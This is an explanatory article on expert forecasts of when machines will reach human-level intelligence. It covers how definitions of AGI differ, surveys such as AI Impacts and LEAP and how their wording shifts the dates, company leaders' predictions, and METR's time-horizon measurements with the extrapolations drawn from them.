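# When machines will think like humans: what experts forecast, why they disagree, and how to weigh the disagreement

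## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are made

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do what human minds do. Researchers have made them since the field took shape in the 1950s, and economists, company heads and forecasting websites now make them too. The dates range from a few years to several centuries away, and some people think machines will never get there. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about technology and the brain, but some of it arises because forecasters use the same words for different achievements.

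In June 2017, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists and writers, "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" Eight of them answered in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*.

| Respondent | Answer | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, cofounder of Singularity University | By 2029 | Machines that match and then exceed people wherever people are still ahead |
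| Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA | "Soon" | Cheap devices with the raw computing power of a brain |
| Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* | Credibly within "a small number of decades", with great uncertainty both ways | Human-level AI, which he separates from hardware |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist at New York University | Perhaps 20 to 50 years | Reading, comprehending and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people do |
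| Martine Rothblatt, founder of the Terasem Movement | In the 21st century | Not stated, though she goes on to describe computerized versions of people |
| Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em* | A century or so with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Computers that displace brains in almost all jobs |
| Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM Watson | No date | A brain with traits such as empathy and ingenuity |
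| Rodney Brooks, roboticist and chairman of Rethink Robotics | Well over 100 years, "maybe many hundred" | Machines recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans |

Crowder (2017), who drew attention to the feature in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, remarked that the respondents' beliefs were "all over the lot". But the last column of the table varies as much as the middle one. Brooks changed the magazine's question the most. Before giving a date, he replaced it with one about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He then gave a separate forecast of 50 to 100 years for machines as intelligent and as conscious as dogs.

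Summaries can easily lose these distinctions. Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017) summarized the feature for a wider audience and gave "50 to 100 years" as Brooks's date for computers as capable as the brain, though he had given that date for dog-level capability. It also placed Hanson's forecast within the 21st century, omitting both his condition about emulation and his figure of two to four centuries. Readers who saw only this summary would have thought the skeptics far less skeptical than they were.

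### Five targets

Forecasts of when machines will think like humans are easier to understand if we distinguish five possible achievements: hardware equal to the brain, a copied brain, human-level performance on tasks, thinking by human-like processes, and conscious experience.

Hardware is the easiest to put in numbers. A computer equals the brain in this sense when it carries out as many elementary operations per second. Bostrom guessed that the cortex performs something like 10^16 or 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts. He expected machines to reach rough equivalence before long, but considered progress in algorithms separate and less predictable. Schmidhuber based his forecast of "soon" on hardware, writing that computing gets roughly ten times cheaper every five years. He estimated that all ten billion human brains together perform at most about 10^30 operations per second, which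 allows 10^20 for each, or between a hundred and ten thousand times Bostrom's figures. At Schmidhuber's rate of price decline, closing that gap would take ten to twenty years.

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior, and Hanson's nearer date depends on somebody achieving it. It requires detailed data about that brain as well as fast computers. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, profiled in Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains*, planned to start with a simulated unit of a young rat's neocortex, then gather more measurements, derive more rules from them and build up to a human brain. He thought the first simulations would need about 10^18 calculations per second. Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, and won a prize for high-performance computing. Markram challenged the claim,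 in a quarrel that Scientific American called the "catfight". The prize could not settle the dispute, because a program can match a brain in scale without reproducing the behavior of any animal.

Most forecasts today concern performance on tasks. Marcus meant this, and Kurzweil seems to have meant it too. The best-known wording comes from the surveys of the research group AI Impacts, which ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition does not specify how the machines do the work. The researchers tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

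Some people think that what matters most is how a machine produces its results. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that definitions based on performance leave out the architecture that makes intelligence genuine, and so give engineers no direction. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite view in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They compared nine definitions and concluded that a good one should focus on capabilities rather than processes, so that a machine could qualify without thinking or understanding as people do. One reason they give is that it is much easier to measure what a machine can do than whether it thinks.

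Conscious experience, the target that Brooks added, is harder still to check. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Morris and colleagues call that framing impractical because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. Without one, nobody can yet determine whether a forecast of machine consciousness has come true.

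One system can reach some of these targets and miss others. A program that did every desk job better and more cheaply than the staff would have reached human-level performance on cognitive tasks, and its hardware may well exceed a brain's computing power. But it would not be a copy of anyone's brain, it might work quite differently from a person, and whether it was conscious would be an open question. A faithful emulation of a human brain running at a thousandth of natural speed would reproduce a brain and its processes, but it would take almost three years to do a day's work, so it would not count as HLMI.

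Kurzweil and Brooks disagree partly because they are forecasting different things, but they also disagree about when machines will match human intelligence. Brooks's revised question would let both be right if capable machines came in 2029 and recognizably conscious ones a century later. In his next answer, however, Brooks left out consciousness and said that "intelligent computers like humans" are well over 100 years away.

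### Definitions of AGI

The task target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can replace human intelligence wherever an operation needs it. His description combines the brain's machinery with its abilities. Shane Legg independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, and the researchers who adopted it mostly defined AGI by its abilities alone.

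They did not agree on a test, and the main differences concern which people a machine must match, and at what.

- OpenAI's charter asks for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Morris and colleagues prefer a ladder to a single line. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and higher rungs require the 90th percentile, the 99th and finally everybody.
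- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten cognitive domains equally, using tests adapted from human psychology, and say plainly that they mean human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI.
- Burnell and colleagues would compare a system, on ten faculties, with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

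HLMI is a harder standard to meet than all of these except the top level of the ladder, because it requires machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than human workers. So a person could expect AGI by one of the less demanding definitions soon and HLMI much later without contradiction.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the test. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, it earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such an uneven profile fails any definition that requires a system to match humans in every area. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released in September 2026. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser compares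 that claim with two others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers of the AGI movement, thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one would not need the whole internet to learn.

Some researchers reject human ability as the benchmark. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not really general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That measure may be a better guide for engineers, but it is less help in forecasting when machines will match people, because it doesn't define a point at which they have done so.

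Forecasts may also refer to different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these, and economists usually forecast the last. One expert who predicts AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major impact on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

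### Medians, tails and conditions

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that AI researchers use "timeline" to mean when they expect AGI to arrive. A careful timeline spreads probabilities over many years. None of the eight respondents in 2017 attached a probability to a date.

An invented example shows what the usual summary figures mean. Suppose a forecaster imagines ten equally likely futures, in which AGI arrives in 2029, 2033, 2037, 2042, 2050, 2062, 2080, 2110, 2180 and never. Her 10% year is 2029, because AGI has arrived by then in one of the ten futures. Her 50% year, or median, is 2050, and her 90% year is 2180. A newspaper that reported only "AGI in 2050" would leave out the four in ten chance she gives to AGI by 2042 and the one in ten chance she gives to never. An average would be a worse summary, because it cannot include "never"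 and because the two latest dates raise the average of the other nine futures to 2069.

A conditional forecast gives a date assuming that some other event does or does not happen. Suppose that in two of her ten futures, the one with AGI in 2110 and the one without it, a war or a treaty halts research for decades. If someone asks her to assume no such halt, she removes those two. Four of the remaining eight have AGI by 2042, so her conditional median is 2042, eight years earlier than her original median, even though her beliefs have not changed.

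Real surveys contain such conditions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", then asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years and offered a box marked "never". Their medians therefore don't account for the chance of a disruption. Hanson's 2017 answer was also conditional, and turning it into a single date would require his probability that brain emulation succeeds, which he did not give. Conditions can also make a forecast more useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how different investment or diplomatic choices would change a timeline, since officials cannot tell from a probability alone whether their own decisions would shift it.

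### Four ways to produce a date

The oldest method is individual judgment, in which one person weighs what they know and names a year, as Kurzweil and Brooks did. This is useful because the forecaster gives reasons that other people can challenge. But these forecasts often lack probabilities and sometimes don't define what is being forecast, which makes them hard to score afterwards.

Surveys put the same question to many people, usually researchers, and a panel survey questions the same people repeatedly over time. Respondents either estimate the probability that the machine will exist by a given year, or estimate the year by which that probability will reach a given level. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both formats. Analysts then combine the answers into one distribution, and the method they use affects the result somewhat. Surveys show how opinion varies across a field, but the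 wording of a question can change the answers, and people enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to work in it.

Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone and reward accuracy with points or money. Forecasters can revise at any time, so the combined forecast responds to news faster than a yearly survey does. The questions have to be narrower than a survey's, because somebody must eventually rule on whether the event has occurred. One question on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, defines AGI as a single unified system that passes a list of tests, including a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation. The question's text describes this as "an arguably somewhat lower bar". A related question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), displays the crowd's 25%, 50% and 75% years, along with the share of probability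 that falls after 2199. For the invented forecaster above, the same display would read 2037, 2050, 2110 and 10 percent. Distant dates are a further problem for markets that use real money, because a bet ties up the bettor's funds until the question resolves.

Models extrapolate measured trends to a chosen threshold. Some, such as the Biological Anchors model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, project when enough computing power to match an estimate drawn from the brain will become affordable. Others start from what AI systems can already do. The research organization METR tracks a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach a threshold H in d × log₂(H/H₀) months. For example, a hypothetical horizon of 10 hours that doubles every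 six months would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, after four doublings, or two years. If it doubled every three months, it would take one year. Building such a model requires writing down the assumptions, so others can change them and see how far the date moves. But the builder still has to judge whether the trend will last, and whether a machine that can finish a month-long task has reached the target the forecast is meant to predict.

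## What surveys of experts find, and how the wording moves the date

In the earliest well-known poll, from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Their median answer was about 50 years. In 2006, a Dartmouth College conference marked 50 years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The organizers asked participants when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and "more than 50 years" and "never" each got 41% of the votes.

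Later surveys produced earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports their median estimates as even odds around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports even odds by 2060, from a survey run in 2019.

These results don't establish a trend, because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a far stricter test than Müller and Bostrom's, which asked for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. One of Müller and Bostrom's groups also came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, which few people attend if they think such intelligence is impossible. To show that opinion has changed, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question several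 times.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run such a survey four times. Its researchers write to everyone they can reach who recently published at leading AI venues. They started with two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and expanded to six venues in 2023. The table shows the year by which each group, taken together, saw a 50% chance of HLMI. The last column shows the same for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.

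| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some sources give the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, which *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported. Later corrections to the data and code moved it by a year. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. For the 2024 survey, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and then removed people they had invited by mistake. They published the results in September 2026, so even the newest answers in the series predate almost two years of AI development.

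The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but because six years had passed, the wait fell from 45 years to about 38. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the end of 2024 it had moved another five years earlier, leaving a wait of 18 years.

The researchers checked whether the wider pool of 2023 had caused the jump and found no notable effect. It is harder to explain why the date for doing everything moved 13 years earlier when predictions for particular tasks hardly changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also covers 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Predictions for 21 of them moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

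Dates within a single survey can also conflict. In 2023 the respondents gave even odds of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better than people, including mathematics. Each respondent may have been consistent, because each saw only four of the survey's 39 tasks. But this pattern would be unlikely if every respondent had worked from an explicit model of progress. The dates look more like quick impressions, formed one question at a time.

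### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 respondents expected full automation of labor 69 years later than HLMI, which is inconsistent on an ordinary reading. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job that way too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Both questions also came with an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

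AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so a difference in temperament between the two groups can't explain the gap. The gap also wasn't unique to 2023. It exceeded 60 years in each of the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives 56 years for the fourth.

The researchers say they do not know the cause, though they offer some candidates. Respondents may have thought of an occupation as including physical work, and of a task as something done at a computer. They may have slipped into forecasting when employers would actually replace people, in spite of the instruction. The lead-up to the questions also differed. People in the FAOL group first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured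 the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. (Computer and mathematical occupations, the respondents' own line of work, topped the list of suggestions.)

Another possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, reports that the HLMI group saw an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110. As a rough check, suppose the FAOL group had the same view of the technology but also saw a chance *d* of a disruption that would delay full automation until after 2116. Their probability of full automation by 2116 would then be about 0.8 × (1 − *d*), which equals the reported 50% when *d* is roughly 37%.

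But that value of *d* doesn't fit the forecasts for earlier dates. HLMI had slightly better than even odds by 2051, so a 37% chance of disruption would put FAOL at about 32% that year, but the FAOL group gave only 20%. Matching the 20% requires a *d* of around 60%, and science would have to recover in time for some of the disrupted futures to reach automation by 2116. A *d* that high would mean that AI researchers consider a major disruption more likely than not. Some of them may, but it is hard to believe that the typical respondent does, so the missing condition probably explains only part of the gap.

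Whatever the cause, the choice of question changed the forecast more than a year of startling progress did. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date became 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Adamczewski also found evidence that the HLMI figure gets far more coverage than the FAOL one, so most people who have heard that AI researchers expect human-level machines in the 2040s probably haven't heard the later FAOL date.

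### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts uses both common answer formats. Half the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the rest give the probability that it will be reached by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now. A person with settled views would give matching answers in either format.

In 2023, the answers from people who named years implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the answers from people who gave probabilities implied a 50% chance by 2057. AI Impacts weights the two forms of the question equally, so its headline date of 2047 falls between them.

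The raw answers show the same thing. People asked to name years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. People asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% for HLMI within 20 years, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. For FAOL, the first group gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while the second gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years.

The effect also appears with concrete milestones, so the vagueness of "human-level intelligence" does not fully explain it. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those who named years instead, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts does not know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

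Combining the answers involves further choices. Averaging the years doesn't work well, because some people gave enormous numbers, which pushed the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI to 1,310 years. AI Impacts instead fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

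The mean and median can be far apart. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, for example, the mean is about 31% and the median is 5%. The two highest estimates raise the mean, but the median would still be 5% if both were lowered to 6%. In the real survey data, the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later.

Adamczewski also pools the task and occupation questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the famous 2047 date from the same survey. He advises against quoting the 50% date alone and would rather report the 20% and 80% dates together with the spread of opinion. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

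One large group of respondents puts the probability of full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another puts it near certainty. A single curve drawn between the two groups describes a view that few people hold. Respondents seem only vaguely aware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

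### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

Unlike these surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. A sample of the public also answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which the institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

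The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work, exempts up to a tenth of the tasks and allows a higher running cost, but the 90th-percentile requirement makes it harder. A footnote to the same article sets the bar at beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be stricter still.

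The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' median of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of that, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the conditional figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. The experts' unconditional median is therefore about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is 40%, so their unconditional median must also be later than the published one. The calculation is approximate because it treats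 a group's separate medians as one person's beliefs, but the correction of seven or eight years is larger than the difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

The forecasts are also harder to interpret because the question asked when more than half of LEAP panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. A vote gives the question a definite answer without anyone having to test a system on nine tenths of the tasks in every office job in the economy. But the vote could come well after AGI arrives, or before it. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2035, and expects colleagues to argue about it for ten years, should answer 2045. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives by 2100 but fails to convince more than half the panel.

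The institute had already misdescribed the answers to this sort of question. In LEAP's first wave, it asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. It then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. A critic pointed out that these are different quantities, and the institute corrected its description. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote.

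LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their minds, and so far they have done so gradually. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

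The panel also forecast progress on METR's time horizon for software tasks. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. While the survey was still open, a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what the median expert expected for the end of the year. So the experts apparently expect machines to do a day's programming fairly reliably long before they beat strong professionals in every office job.

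As in other surveys, the medians in LEAP don't show how widely experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### Votes on methods, and tests on platforms

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method rather than timing, so a researcher who thinks current methods are inadequate may still expect better ones soon.

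In a small poll from October 2026, some researchers said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and also that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the online survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI or machine learning papers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 66%. But 52.4% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must be in both groups.

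With 103 respondents, the margin of error on a figure like 22.3% is about eight points either way, even if the sample is otherwise perfect, so the dates deserve little weight. Under LEAP's majority-vote rule, AGI would count as not having arrived even if more than a fifth of researchers thought it had, as in this poll.

Forecasting platforms avoid such votes by naming tests in advance. The Metaculus question about the first general AI system requires, among other things, that a single system pass a long Turing test and assemble a scale-model car from written instructions. This takes some physical skill, which LEAP leaves out, but nothing close to superiority in every office job. A system could meet the Metaculus criteria while most of LEAP's panel denied that it was AGI, or convince the panel without being able to build the car. The two groups' median dates could therefore be many years apart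 without either group being wrong.

### Who answers, and who declines

Between 85% and 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in its two latest surveys did not take part, so the results could be skewed if their views differ from those of the researchers who did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys by noting that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the team offered payment and sent many reminders. Low response rates are also normal for mailings of this size. An analysis of 199 other surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

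The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84% of it. Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

Checking whether respondents' opinions are typical is harder than checking their degrees. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer because he felt many of them took the perspective of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. AI Impacts accepts that some researchers stay away for such reasons, and that people who work on AI safety are probably keener than average to take part, but argues that both groups are small. Only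 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little thought gave the same median risk of human extinction or something similar, 5%. This is a good argument about the risk estimate but a weaker one about timelines, since respondents with typical views on risk may still forecast untypical dates.

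Forecasts also depend on where researchers work. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, whose staff publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Including more of those staff might well have made the forecast date earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI.

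The contrast with the public is sharper. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published the study. It found that 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Some of that second difference must come from the jobs themselves, because AI is much further along in programming than in nursing or plumbing.

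According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and the median expert expects far less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. People closer to building these systems thus tend to expect more progress. Those inside the companies see new models first, which could make them better informed. But they also chose to work there, often because they already believed in the technology, and many own shares in the companies. An engineer who joined because she expected AGI soon, and who has since watched unreleased models improve, would give an early date for both reasons, and a survey that records only the date can't separate them.

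## The case that human-level machines are years away

The earliest dates come mostly from the heads of AI companies and a few people who forecast AI full time. Several of them moved their dates closer in October and November 2026.

| Forecaster | What they expect | Date | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Machines that match people wherever people are still ahead | By 2029 | 2017 |
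| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | 2027 or 2028 | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | A company target, still in place in November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | November 2026 |
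| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

The forecasts differ more in their targets than in their dates. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), which also relays Amodei's remark, describes a demanding test proposed by Hassabis, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. OpenAI's date is a goal for building a model that can advance research on deep learning and on making AI safe. The company says it is "making strong progress" toward that goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such a model could exist years before a machine that can do everything a human mind can.

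Hassabis has quickly moved his forecast closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and that by May 2026 he suggested 2030 or possibly sooner. By October he was "updating nearer and nearer". New evidence may not explain all of the change, since he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

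The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its targets more carefully. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as one that exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That assumption is significant because in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

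These forecasters make the same four-step argument. Companies keep training models with more computing power and better methods. The models' measured ability rises with those inputs, steadily enough to extrapolate. The models then speed up progress by doing some of the research that produces their successors. And weaknesses that once looked fundamental have tended to shrink soon after researchers began to measure them, so the remaining ones probably will too.

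Growth in the inputs is the least disputed step, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly. That would slow progress unless automated research made up the difference.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of ability over time is METR's time horizon, which the organization introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, though it has to estimate the length of some tasks. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

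p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure how long tasks take people, and that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely among them. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

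| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
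| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-tested older models on a revised set of 228 tasks. In March METR corrected an error in its method that had affected its measurements, so these figures are approximate. Astra's result comes from a further revision in November, which added much longer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes that revision. The working-week figure is also third-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information.

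From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days using only models released since 2024. The same calculation on its previous set of tasks gave 109 days, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The change also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

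### From sixteen hours to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, so getting from one to the other takes about seven doublings. Starting from March 2026, machines would be able to handle year-long tasks by July 2028 if the length of task they can handle doubled every four months, and by April 2030 if it doubled every seven. Starting from Astra's 40-hour week in September 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months, gives May 2028. These dates help explain why so many company forecasts fall between 2028 and 2030.

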